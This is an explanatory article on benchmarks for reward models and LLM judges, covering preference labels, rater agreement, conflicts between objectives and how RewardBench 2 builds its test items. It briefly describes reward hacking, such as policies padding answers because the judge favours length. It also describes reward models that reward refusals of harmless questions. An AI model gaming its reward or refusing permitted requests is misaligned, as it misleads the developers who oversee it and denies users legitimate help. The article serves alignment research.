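# Reward model benchmarks for multi-objective alignment and their use in choosing judge models

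## Reward models, judges and what a benchmark of them measures

A reward model is a program, usually a language model with a modified last layer, that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score for how good the answer is. Developers use these scores to train other language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the model being trained (the policy) learns to produce answers that score well. Developers use a reward model because people could not read every answer generated during training. An ordinary chat model with written grading instructions can do the same job, and any model that does it can be called a judge.

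Developers usually want a policy's answers to be helpful, correct and harmless, and preferably concise. Each of these qualities is an objective, and a judge has to weigh them against each other when they conflict. A benchmark for judges is a fixed set of answers with known labels, used to measure how often a judge agrees with the labels. Its main advantage is that it saves computing. The direct way to evaluate a judge is to train a policy with it and see how the policy turns out, and *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that this takes a great deal of computing.

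### Learning a score from comparisons

The training data for a reward model are preference pairs: a prompt with two answers, one of which a labeller has marked as better (the chosen answer) and the other as worse (the rejected one). The labels record who won, while the developer wants scores. The usual bridge between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to analyse paired comparisons. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, derives the version in use today. Every answer has a hidden strength p, and answer A beats answer B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as e^r, where r is the score, gives:

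P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B)

Suppose A scores 3 and B scores 2. The gap d is 1, so A should win 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%, of comparisons. A gap of 2 implies 88%, and a gap of 0 implies 50%. Scores of 103 and 102 would also give 73%, because only the gap enters the formula. A score therefore means nothing on its own, and a 3 from one reward model can't be compared with a 3 from another. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, ran 27 models through the same tests and for this reason did not compare score gaps across them.

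To build a reward model, developers take a language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with a small linear layer, which turns the model's internal state at the end of an answer into a single score. They run both answers of each pair through the model and adjust its parameters to reduce the loss, −log P(chosen beats rejected). With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.31 if the chosen answer scores 1 point higher than the rejected one and 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower, so the pairs that the model ranks wrongly affect its parameters most.

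This procedure loses some information. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) note in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* that a pair of answers rated 1 and 5 gets the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3. According to Lambert, Meta's Llama 2 team added a margin to the loss to keep the strength of the preference, then dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains. A single score per answer also cannot represent circular preferences, where people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

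### What the word "better" hides

For multi-objective training, the more serious loss is that the label doesn't record why one answer is better. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes a prompt asking for a detailed guide to building a homemade tattoo gun. One answer lists the parts and the steps, while another refuses and warns about infection and scarring. The guide is more helpful and the refusal is safer, so this is a conflict pair, meaning that one objective favours the first answer and another favours the second. The benchmark labels the refusal as better.

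Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, the guide rates 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, and the refusal rates 0.2 and 0.9. The guide wins by 0.60 to 0.55 if both objectives count equally, but the refusal wins by 0.69 to 0.48 if safety carries 70% of the weight. The label records which response won but not the weights. A reward model trained on it might learn that danger outweighs usefulness for this sort of request, that refusals score well, or that short answers do. All three lessons fit this pair equally well, but they can lead to different scores on other prompts, such as a harmless question that contains an alarming word.

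The same ambiguity arises when the objectives agree. Huo and colleagues give an example with a short, correct answer about what mitochondria do in a cell and a long, wrong one. The reward model RM-Mistral-7B scores the short answer 1.23 and the long one −0.92. By the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap of 2.15 means roughly a 90% chance that a person would prefer the short answer. Nobody can tell from the two scores whether the model responded to the correctness, the brevity or both.

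### Judges with one score, many scores or written instructions

One way to address this problem is to have the reward model score each objective separately. ArmoRM, built by Wang and colleagues, scores 19 objectives, including helpfulness, correctness, truthfulness, verbosity, safety and code readability. It adds a layer with one output per objective to a Llama 3 reward model with 8 billion parameters. The objectives come from eight datasets in which people or language models rated individual answers. Wang and colleagues rescaled these ratings to between 0 and 1 and fitted the new layer to predict them by minimising squared error, so this stage doesn't need pairs of answers.

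Ranking two answers still takes a single number. Wang and colleagues considered fixed weights too rigid: a prompt that could easily draw out an unsafe answer needs a large weight on safety, while a request for help with a maths problem does not. They therefore added a second, small network, the gate, which reads only the prompt and outputs 19 weights, none of them negative, that sum to 1. The final score is the weighted sum:

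score = w₁ × s₁ + w₂ × s₂ + … + w₁₉ × s₁₉

Here each s is the answer's score on one objective, and each w is the weight the gate assigns to that objective for this prompt. On the tattoo-gun request, a gate that works as intended would put much of the weight on safety. Most of the 19 scores rise with verbosity, and nonnegative weights cannot cancel this out. Before summing, Wang and colleagues therefore subtract a multiple of the verbosity score from each score, chosen so that the adjusted score has zero correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset.

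ArmoRM is hard to analyse because the weights on its objectives change with the prompt, so no single direction in the model's internal space corresponds to "higher reward" on every prompt. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for looking inside reward models, uses ArmoRM as a stress test for this reason. The separate scores let a developer see which objective decided a comparison, but they don't remove the ambiguity in the labels. The gate learns its weights from ordinary preference pairs, through the Bradley-Terry loss, while the rest of the model stays frozen. Those pairs record only which answer won, so how far safety should outweigh helpfulness on a given prompt still has to be inferred.

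A prompted judge is a general language model that a developer gives the prompt, the answers and instructions for comparing them. It needs no extra layer and often no extra training. Lambert reproduces the instructions from MT-Bench, an early chat benchmark. Under these instructions, the model should consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, ignore the order and length of the answers, explain its comparison, and then output a verdict of A, B or a tie. The instructions don't assign weights to the six qualities, so the trade-off between them depends on the model used. With other prompts, the model grades one answer at a time, and developers can use the grade like a reward model's score.

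Some developers train a language model to write a critique and then a verdict. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) distinguishes training that checks only the verdict from training that also checks the critique. If only the verdict is checked, a judge can earn full credit for the right answer even when its reasoning is bad.

A rubric, which is a list of written criteria often specific to one prompt, leaves a prompted judge less discretion. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives a formula in which the judge scores the answer on each criterion and the reward is the weighted sum of those scores. One of Lambert's examples is a rubric for a museum curator's request for five obscure artifacts for an exhibition. Some of its ten criteria are hard rules, such as exactly five artifacts, each from a different culture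 and period, and others are looser principles, such as clarity and the absence of needless detail. Another recipe in Lambert's book gives desirable features weights from 1 to 5 and common mistakes a weight of −1 or −2, so an answer with two desirable features weighted 5 and 3 and one mistake weighted −1 scores 7.

People can read such weights and argue about them, which is much harder with the output of ArmoRM's gate. But *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) warns that when a rubric misses an important requirement, the reward can mislead even if the judge's written feedback reads fluently.

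### How a judge's scores reach the policy

Best-of-N is the simplest use of a judge. The policy generates N answers to a prompt, the judge scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. The policy's parameters don't change, and only the order of the scores matters.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO) are reinforcement learning algorithms, and they do change the policy. During training the policy generates fresh answers, the judge scores them, and each update makes the better answers more likely. The two algorithms differ in how they decide what "better" means:

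- PPO trains an additional model, the value function, to predict how much reward to expect. An answer gets credit for beating the prediction.
- GRPO does without the value function and generates a group of answers to the same prompt. The credit for each answer is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four answers score 1, 2, 3 and 6, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation about 1.9, so the best answer gets +1.6 and the worst −1.1.

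Both algorithms limit how much a single update can change the policy, and RLHF runs usually add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Judging is harder here than in a one-off comparison because the policy keeps changing and can move towards answers unlike those in the judge's training data. The policy is also rewarded for anything the judge overrates. Reward hacking occurs when the score rises without the improvement it is meant to measure. Wang and colleagues give the example of policies that write longer answers than necessary because the reward model favours length.

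In direct preference optimization (DPO), judging happens before training, so no judge has to run during it. A judge or a person first labels the better answer in each of a set of pairs. Training then raises the policy's probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. Many developers repeat the cycle by generating new answers with the updated policy, labeling them with a reward model, and training again. Wang and colleagues cite several studies in which this iterative version beat the original by large margins.

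A policy trained with DPO can also act as a judge, because the ratio of its probability for an answer to the frozen copy's works as a score. This is why ordinary chat models appear on reward model leaderboards.

### Ranking accuracy and RewardBench

Benchmarks mostly report ranking accuracy, the share of test items on which the judge scores the chosen answer above every rejected one. Random guessing gets 50% with two answers per item and 25% with four. A win by 0.01 counts as much as a win by 5, which discards information but lets people compare judges that use different scoring scales.

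Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, introduced RewardBench in March 2024, and it became the first widely used benchmark of this kind. Before that, developers tended to test reward models on held-out parts of older preference datasets, where accuracy topped out at 60 to 70% because the human labellers disagreed with one another. Lambert and colleagues wanted pairs with a reason for the label that someone could verify, such as a bug or a wrong fact. Each item is a trio of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. The main dataset has four sections:

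| Section | Items | Typical contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | A good answer against a clearly weaker one |
| Chat Hard | 456 | An answer to the question against a polished answer to a slightly different one |
| Safety | 740 | A refusal against a harmful answer, or a proper answer against a needless refusal |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | Correct code or maths against a version with an error |

A fifth section, made of older test sets, counts half as much as each of the others in the overall score.

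In Wang and colleagues' comparison, ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, the highest of the open models. GPT-4 Turbo as a prompted judge scored 84.2, and the single-score reward model from which they built ArmoRM scored 83.6. Most of ArmoRM's gain over that single-score model came from Chat Hard, where accuracy rose from 65.1% to 76.8%, and Reasoning, where it rose from 86.4% to 97.3%. These gains are encouraging for separate scores, but the comparison doesn't isolate their effect. ArmoRM also had further training data, and the pairs that trained its gate included maths solutions from the same collection that supplied RewardBench's maths items.

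The safety results in Lambert and colleagues' paper show that a developer who looks only at a judge's safety average cannot tell whether it wrongly favors refusing harmless requests or answering dangerous ones. Two chat models, tulu-2-dpo-70b and stablelm-2-12b-chat, have nearly the same safety average, 83.9 and 82.6. But on harmless prompts that contain alarming words, the first correctly ranked the answer above the refusal 90.4% of the time and the second only 56.8%. The reward model UltraRM-13b had the opposite fault. It ranked the responses correctly on 94.8% of those harmless prompts but on only 18.0% of dangerous requests, where the refusal should rank higher.

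RewardBench is now of little use for testing strong judges, since a later reward model, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, scores 95.0 on it. Newer benchmarks include RM-Bench, RMB, Preference Proxy Evaluations and RewardBench 2, a harder successor on which leading models score 20 or more points lower. However, Ghazaryan and Dönmez still call RewardBench the standard reward model benchmark and used it to choose which models to study closely. In July 2026, ArmoRM was still one of the two most downloaded dedicated reward models in their pool.

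All of these scores measure agreement with labels. In 2024 Lambert and colleagues wrote that linking such scores to usefulness in RLHF was still a "crucial next step". Malik and colleagues have since concluded that high accuracy is necessary for good RLHF training but does not guarantee it.

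## Choosing objectives and collecting labels for each

Before measuring how often a judge agrees with labels, researchers have to decide which objectives the labels cover and whose judgement counts as correct. When a user asks for something harmful, the most helpful answer and the safest one differ. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave priority to helpfulness in the training data but asked labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A judge that reproduced the training labels perfectly would therefore have disagreed with some of the evaluation labels, even if it interpreted every answer correctly.

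Developers can get labels from people who grade responses on each objective, from people who vote for the best response overall, from programs that check answers, or from other language models.

### Human ratings for each objective

*HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), a dataset from the chip maker Nvidia, splits helpfulness into parts. The team, a different one from ArmoRM's, hired about 200 annotators in the United States to rate answers from 0 to 4 on five attributes: overall helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity (how much expertise the answer took to write) and verbosity (how much detail it contains). The dataset has 37,120 rated answers. Annotators rated each answer on its own, so 20 answers to a prompt need 20 ratings, while comparing every pair would take 190 comparisons.

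Ratings like these show how good an answer looks on one attribute and how far it is ahead of another answer, but not how to trade the attributes off against each other. For complexity and verbosity, they don't even show whether a higher rating is better, since a long answer may suit one user and annoy another.

The ratings also help a developer decide which objectives need a separate test. In HelpSteer, helpfulness has a correlation of 0.85 with correctness, 0.63 with coherence, 0.26 with verbosity and 0.24 with complexity. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) rated answers from stronger models on the same attributes, and the correlation with correctness rose to 0.94 while the one with verbosity fell to 0.06. A separate correctness test on this data would therefore mostly repeat the helpfulness test. The coherence ratings no longer distinguished answers well, because the average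 score was 3.64 out of 4.

Raters agree about some attributes much more than others. HelpSteer2 measured this with a weighted form of Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and which penalises a disagreement between ratings of 0 and 4 far more than one between 0 and 1. The first round of ratings gave 0.47 for helpfulness and 0.17 for coherence. HelpSteer2 then clarified the guidelines, used three to five raters per answer, kept the three who agreed most, and removed raters who often disagreed with the others. Agreement rose to 0.71 for helpfulness and 0.39 for coherence. Dropping the roughly 10% of samples on which raters still differed widely about helpfulness raised these to 0.79 and 0.43.

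Clearer guidelines probably improved the labels, but part of the rise in agreement came from excluding about half of all annotations, since discarding disagreement always raises agreement. The team acknowledged that some of the differences came from personal preference rather than misunderstanding. A benchmark built from the remaining annotations tests judges on the cases people find easiest to agree about.

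*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) is a common source of harmlessness labels. It provides 265,000 question-and-answer pairs with safety labels, covering 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity. It also provides 166,800 preference labels. Some record separate judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness, and others record a single judgment that trades off the two.

There is some evidence that separate labels for each objective are more reliable than a single overall label. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) found in *Safe RLHF* that crowdworkers agreed with each other 69.0% of the time about helpfulness and 66.5% about safety, but only 61.7% about overall preference. In spot checks, the researchers approved at least 90% of the separate labels and under 80% of the combined ones. This is what one would expect if each crowdworker had to decide for themselves how to weigh the two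 objectives when giving an overall preference.

Graded ratings need a cut-off before they can serve as right and wrong answers. Huo and colleagues built their benchmark, MRMBench, from HelpSteer and PKU-SafeRLHF, and made an easy and a hard version by merging grades. The easy version counts both minor and severe harm as "harmful", while the hard version keeps minor harm separate. For helpfulness, the easy version counts grades 0 to 2 as unhelpful and 3 to 4 as helpful, partly because this splits the data fairly evenly, 42% to 58%. Answers with the middle grade, 2, are therefore labeled unhelpful largely for reasons unrelated to the answers themselves.

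### Votes, automatic checks and labels from language models

Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors give a prompt to two unnamed models and vote for the answer they prefer. Preference Proxy Evaluations, one of the newer benchmarks, takes its human-preference items from these votes. Their main advantage is realism, since people vote on questions they chose to ask. But each vote is an overall judgment, so like any ordinary preference label, it doesn't show which qualities decided it. Visitors who ask a question because they don't know the answer will also find it hard to recognize a wrong one.

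Where they apply, automatic checks avoid rater disagreement because repeated runs give the same label. A program can compare the final number in a maths solution with a known result, or run code against a set of tests. But each check covers only what it was written to test. A solution can reach the correct number through a faulty derivation, and unit tests can't measure whether an explanation suits a beginner.

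Programs can also label brevity. In *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) marked the shorter of two summaries of a Reddit post as better on conciseness. The rule is consistent but rather crude, because a summary that leaves out the point of the post still wins if it is shorter.

Labels from a language model are the cheapest way to cover objectives that a program can't check. For the UltraFeedback dataset, GPT-4 rated the helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness of answers to about 64,000 prompts on a scale from 1 to 5. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan et al., 2023) compared GPT-4 with three human annotators on 400 pairs of answers. GPT-4 agreed with an individual annotator 59.7% of the time on average, and with the majority of the three 68.6% of the time. Ties were allowed, so chance agreement is 33%. The annotators agreed with each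 other about as often as GPT-4 agreed with them.

On those figures, GPT-4 can replace one annotator about as well as another annotator could. But its errors are less likely to cancel out. If a thousand people label a dataset, their individual biases partly average out, whereas a GPT-4 bias toward some style of answer affects every label. A judge with the same bias can then score well because of it. Wang, Dong and colleagues declined to use GPT-4 for HelpSteer because nobody clearly understood its biases as an annotator, and because OpenAI's terms forbid using its output to develop competing models.

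### Measuring whether objectives conflict

Once each objective has its own labels, a developer can check how much the objectives conflict before building a benchmark or training anything. The simplest measure is the conflict rate, which is the share of pairs on which two objectives have different winners, counting only pairs with a winner on both. If the winners were independent, the objectives would conflict on half of these pairs. A rate well below 50% means the objectives tend to favour the same answer, and a rate well above 50% means they tend to favour different ones.

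A second measure uses scores instead of labels. The developer generates answers with the model that is about to be trained, scores them on both objectives, and computes the correlation. This shows whether the answers that the scorer rates higher on one objective are also the ones it tends to rate higher on the other.

In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) used ArmoRM scores to compute both measures for helpfulness paired with seven other objectives. They then trained models with a multi-objective version of DPO at several weightings to see whether the paired objectives would improve together. Verbosity appears twice in their results because they trained once towards longer answers and once towards shorter ones.

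| Objective paired with helpfulness | Labels from | Conflict rate | Score correlation | Weightings at which both improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | People | 2.7% | 0.98 | All |
| Coherence | People | 6.7% | 0.91 | All |
| Complexity | People | 20.2% | 0.10 | Two of five |
| More verbosity | People | 22.6% | −0.16 | One |
| Less verbosity | People | 77.4% | 0.16 | None |
| Instruction following | GPT-4 | 16.4% | 0.88 | None |
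| Honesty | GPT-4 | 18.1% | 0.85 | None |
| Truthfulness | GPT-4 | 19.2% | 0.81 | None |

The two verbosity rates add up to 100% because they come from the same pairs. Helpfulness and length conflict on 23% of the pairs when longer responses count as better, and on 77% when shorter ones do. So whether an objective conflicts with helpfulness can depend entirely on which end of the scale the developer wants.

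The table also gives a rough estimate of how many conflict pairs a benchmark could draw from existing data. A thousand HelpSteer pairs with no tie on either objective would contain about 27 conflicts between helpfulness and correctness, too few for a serious test, but several hundred between helpfulness and brevity.

The measures predicted the training results fairly well on human labels. They failed on GPT-4's labels, where all three pairs looked compatible but the second objective got worse at every weighting. Tsoi and Dönmez traced part of this to the trained models' rambling, repetitive answers, which ran up to about 970 words. When they regenerated the answers with a control on repetition, both scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15. This doesn't settle whether the objectives are compatible, because ArmoRM scored both sets of answers and may simply give repetitive text lower scores. The study also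 used one 7-billion-parameter model per dataset and a single training run per setting.

The Reddit summaries show a stronger conflict than most of these pairs. Chen and colleagues found that in 60% of 92,858 examples, the summary that people preferred for quality lost on conciseness. Conciseness there only means being shorter, so people preferred the longer summary about 60% of the time, only 10 points above the 50% expected if the objectives were unrelated. This preference could reflect a real trade-off, because longer summaries can cover more of the post, or a habit among the annotators of favouring length, and the labels can't distinguish the two.

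Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, measured how often reward models for different objectives agree in dialogue and summarisation. They had a model generate answers before any training on the objectives, scored the answers with two reward models, one per objective, and counted how often both ranked a pair of answers in the same order. In dialogue, the harmlessness and helpfulness models agreed on only 26% of pairs in each of two datasets, and the humour and helpfulness models agreed on 36% and 38%. In summarisation, the models for overall summary quality and faithfulness to the post agreed on 44%, near the 50% expected if the scores were unrelated.

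When two objectives are nearly independent, changing their weights in multi-objective training can have little effect. Lee and colleagues swapped in another summary-quality model, which also agreed with the faithfulness model 44% of the time. There was little trade-off between the two objectives, so their method produced nearly the same summaries whatever weights they chose, and training a separate policy for each weighting spread the results only slightly.

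These figures depend on the reward models as much as on the objectives. On one of the dialogue datasets, the harmlessness model gave high scores to refusals of innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. Another harmlessness model penalised the same refusals. Some of the measured conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness may come from a reward model that rewards refusals even when the question is harmless. A developer who relies on score correlations should recompute them with a second reward model.

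### The ceiling that disagreement sets

If people disagree about the labels, even a perfect judge can't score 100%. To see how far short it must fall, suppose each pair has one right label, and each of two raters gets it wrong with probability e, independently of the other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

If two raters agree 73% of the time, each is wrong about 16% of the time, since 0.84² + 0.16² is about 0.73. A judge that always picks the right answer then scores only 84% against one rater's labels. Taking the majority of three raters cuts the error rate to about 7% and raises that judge's score to 93%.

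The 73% figure is realistic. Ouyang and colleagues report that the labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, give or take 1.5 points. A separate group, which had not taken the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time, which would put the ceiling at 87%. The project's reward models predicted the preferences of the labellers they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy, and the preferences of labellers held out of training with 69.6% accuracy. A second labeller would have achieved about the same accuracy as the 72.4%, so that result is better than it looks.

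The calculation assumes that every pair is equally easy to get wrong, so it can set the ceiling too high when people want different things. Suppose everyone agrees on half of the pairs, and the other half compare a brief answer with a detailed one, with half of the raters preferring each. Two raters will agree 75% of the time, and the formula gives a ceiling of 85%. But on the contested pairs, any judge will match a random rater only half of the time on average, so the true ceiling is 75%. More generally, if the raters are random draws from one population and choose independently, the ceiling lies between the agreement rate and the formula's result.

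Voting can show where in that range a dataset falls. If errors are independent, the majority of three raters should match a fourth person more often than a single rater does. In the example just given it would match no more often, because a vote can't settle an even split. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) found that labellers agreed with each other, and with the researchers, 72% of the time, and that taking the majority of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers to 77%. Independent errors at a constant rate would have raised it to about 78%, so the optimistic end of the range looks about right for summaries.

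Even these figures don't prove that the minority labels are mistakes. They would be the same if 16% of people had the opposite taste on every pair. Raters can also agree on a wrong label, for instance because they trust a confident tone, and a judge model that chooses correctly is then marked wrong.

Agreement also varies with the objective and the task. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark covering helpfulness and harmlessness, reports that annotators agreed on 70% of helpfulness labels and 86% of harmlessness labels. The table below gives the range for the ceiling in each case, treating each label as one rater's choice between two answers.

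| Labels | Agreement | Ceiling for a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues, overall preference | 72.6% | 73–84% |
| *RMB*, helpfulness | 70% | 70–82% |
| *RMB*, harmlessness | 86% | 86–92% |
| *Safe RLHF*, helpfulness | 69.0% | 69–81% |
| *Safe RLHF*, safety | 66.5% | 67–79% |
| *Safe RLHF*, one combined preference | 61.7% | 62–74% |

A judge with 80% accuracy on both of RMB's objectives, measured against one annotator's labels, would be close to the limit set by human agreement on helpfulness but well short of it on harmlessness. Averaging the two scores would hide this difference. Annotators agree more about harmlessness in RMB but more about helpfulness in Safe RLHF, so a developer can't assume that one objective always has the higher limit. Agreement also varies by task. In *HREF* (2024), an instruction-following benchmark, human agreement ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% across 11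 task categories.

### A separate rubric for each user

When disagreement comes from taste, a benchmark can define the better answer separately for each user instead of using a single right label. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) does this with 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society. Each question comes from a different user and has a rubric of about five points that this user wanted covered. For example, the rubric for one question about a problem at work includes a criterion on communicating with a supervisor.

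Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote a chosen and a rejected answer to each question. Its instructions were to follow the user's rubric in the chosen answer and to avoid satisfying it in the rejected one. Five annotators then rated every answer from 1 to 5, and answers with problems were sent back for rewriting. The chosen answers averaged between 4.8 and 4.9 on the user's criteria, and the rejected ones averaged between 1.4 and 1.5.

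Ma and colleagues' ratings suggest that the pairs differ somewhat in general helpfulness, although the paper describes them as differing only in how well they suit the user. In the society questions, for example, the chosen answers averaged 4.97 for general helpfulness and the rejected ones 4.30, so a judge could sometimes identify the chosen answer from general helpfulness alone. This probably helps explain why the judges did much better than chance without any information about the user. The best of them, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 75.9% in its strongest subject area.

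When given the rubric and the user's history, the same model scored between 97.8% and 99.1%. Most of the shortfall in the 75.9% score therefore came from missing information about what the user wanted, rather than from noisy labels. The higher scores make the method look better than it is, because Gemini wrote one answer to satisfy the rubric and the other to violate it, which makes them easy to tell apart once the rubric is visible. Real users' preferences between two ordinary answers are unlikely to be so clear-cut.

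Using a rubric for each user also requires a way to obtain those rubrics. When Ma and colleagues gave judges the user's past questions instead of a rubric, accuracy fell below its level with no history. It recovered, and often passed that baseline, when a separate model first turned the history into a list of likely criteria.

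## Building test items that separate strong judges from weak ones

A test item separates two judges only if one gets it right and the other gets it wrong. Most RewardBench items are now too easy to separate the best reward models. An item that every judge fails doesn't separate them either, and may be mislabeled. Useful items have one answer that is clearly better and others that a weak judge could easily prefer. Benchmark builders spend much of their effort on those wrong answers.

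### Six domains in RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues organised RewardBench 2 by skill, with a separate method of making wrong answers for each of six domains. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are unreleased questions that people typed into a chatbot, collected with their consent by the WildChat project. The team used classifiers to sort prompts by quality and topic, narrowed the pool to about 3,000, and removed more by hand. They also made sure that no prompt overlapped with twenty widely used language model tests.

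| Domain | Prompts | Right answer | Source of the wrong answers | Check on the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Gets the facts right | Models' own mistakes, plus mistakes made on instruction | Agreement between two language models |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Obeys an added constraint | Attempts that break the constraint | A program, then manual review |
| Maths | 183 | Reaches the correct result | Models' own mistakes | Majority vote, then manual review |
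| Safety | 450 | Declines, at least in part | Models with weak safeguards, or instructions to ignore them | GPT-4o with rubrics, then manual review |
| Focus | 495 | Answers the question asked | Answers to a slightly different question | Manual review of the method, not of each item |
| Ties | 102 | Any of several correct answers | Wrong answers made for the question | Manual review |

Outside Ties, each item has one right answer and three wrong ones.

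For Factuality, GPT-4o first labeled answers as accurate or inaccurate. The team then assembled sets of four answers, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet pick the most accurate one in each, and discarded the roughly 30% of sets on which the two models disagreed. This removes many bad labels, but it also removes any item that GPT-4o got right and Claude got wrong, so the benchmark may be missing some of the hardest factual errors.

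The maths labels needed more human effort. Several models answered each question five times, and the most common result became the reference answer. A small Llama model then marked which answers matched the reference. Neither step is reliable on real users' questions, where correct answers can differ in rounding or units, so the team checked every item by hand. One question asks what kind of triangle has angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. All three wrong answers claim that 80° is more than 90° and call the triangle obtuse.

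Focus items use a method from an earlier benchmark, LLMBar. A language model rewrites the prompt slightly, and answers to the rewritten prompt serve as wrong answers to the original. One user asked for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945. The wrong answers discuss the bomb's effect on international relations, its environmental damage and the shift in American public opinion. Each could be a good answer to some other question, so a judge that considers only writing quality would struggle to tell them from the correct answer.

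Precise instruction following has two objectives, a good answer and obedience to a constraint such as "Answer without the letter u". Malik and colleagues saw no principled way to rank a poor answer that obeys against a good one that doesn't. They therefore took all four answers from the same model, so that quality would be roughly equal, and dropped constraints that ruin an answer, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet. This makes the labels easy to defend, but the items no longer test how a judge weighs quality against obedience. Every leading judge still scores lowest in this domain.

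A judge that always preferred refusals would get full marks on the Safety items, because each item has one answer that declines and three that comply. The original RewardBench included harmless prompts with alarming words to catch this fault. Malik and colleagues tried to keep the labels uncontroversial by leaving out several categories where developers disagree about what a model should do, and by accepting a partial refusal in their rubrics where one is appropriate.

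The answers come from 20 models, apart from a few that people wrote. This variety guards against the unfair advantage that some judges would have if all the answers came from one family of models. When Malik and colleagues had reward models rank eight models' answers to 977 prompts, each type of reward model ranked its own base model's answers slightly higher than other reward models did.

### Why four answers are harder than two

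Suppose a judge picks the better answer in 90% of pairs. On a four-answer item, it has to score the right answer above each of three wrong ones. If its errors were independent, it would succeed on 0.9³, or about 73%, of items. A judge with 95% accuracy on pairs would succeed on about 86%, so the gap between the two judges would grow from 5 points to 13.

The wider gap overstates the improvement, because scores near 73% vary more from sample to sample than scores near 90%. Under the same assumption of independence, a four-answer item separates these two judges about as reliably as scoring its three pairs individually. Most of the gain comes from making three comparisons per prompt rather than from requiring the judge to win all three. The better reason to require all three wins is that this resembles best-of-N sampling, where one overrated answer is enough to displace the right one.

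In practice, a judge's errors on the three comparisons aren't independent. All three involve the same right answer, so a judge that underrates it is likely to lose several of them. A judge that scores four answers at random puts the right one on top 25% of the time, but it would do so only 12.5% of the time if the comparisons were three independent coin flips. The wrong answers can also share a mistake. A judge that accepts 80° as an obtuse angle will probably prefer all three wrong answers about the triangle.

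A judge with 90% accuracy on pairs could score anywhere from 70% to 90% on four-answer items. It would score 90% if its errors always came in threes, so that it got all three pairs wrong on a tenth of the prompts and all three right on the rest. It would score 70% if no item contained more than one error. The 73% from the independence calculation is therefore close to the worst case.

*RMB* tests judges both on pairs and on lists where the best answer has to beat at least two others. On harmlessness, GPT-4o got 81.4% of pairs right. If its errors were independent, it would get at most 0.814², or 66.3%, of the lists right, but it got 68.2%. This small difference is only weak evidence that its errors are correlated, because the pairs and lists contain different comparisons. Judges' scores varied more on the lists than on the pairs, with the standard deviation rising from 7.6 to 12.1 points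 on helpfulness and from 6.9 to 13.2 on harmlessness.

Ties are a further difficulty, because a prompted judge that grades answers one at a time often gives several the same grade. Malik and colleagues give partial credit for ties at the top, with half a point for a two-way tie, a third for a three-way tie, and a quarter if all four answers tie. They also have prompted judges pick the best of all four answers seen together, and they report whichever method gives the higher score. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for answers that often run to thousands of words, counts any tie with a wrong answer as a failure. A judge that gave everything 7 out of 10 would score 25% on a four-answer item with partial credit and zero under *Long-form RewardBench*'s rule.

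In Huang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o scored 60.9% when it chose among the answers and 41.1% when it graded them separately. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 69.2% to 36.7%. Huang and colleagues attribute the drop to judges giving different answers the same grade. The separate-grading score is more relevant to developers who plan to use grades as rewards, because a policy can't learn to prefer one answer over another if both get the same grade.

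### Questions with several right answers

The prompt "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven right answers and any number of wrong ones. A good judge should score all the right answers above all the wrong ones, without strongly preferring red to green. The Ties domain tests both abilities, using questions that Malik and colleagues wrote with some help from AI models.

The score is a weighted combination of two checks. The first is whether every right answer scores above every wrong one. The second is whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the highest and lowest-scoring right answers. Suppose a judge gives red 4.0, green 3.6, violet 3.1 and the wrong answer, brown, 2.5. It passes the first check because violet scores above brown, but fails the second because the right answers are spread over 0.9 points and violet is only 0.6 above brown. If brown scored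 1.5, the gap would be 1.6 and the judge would pass both.

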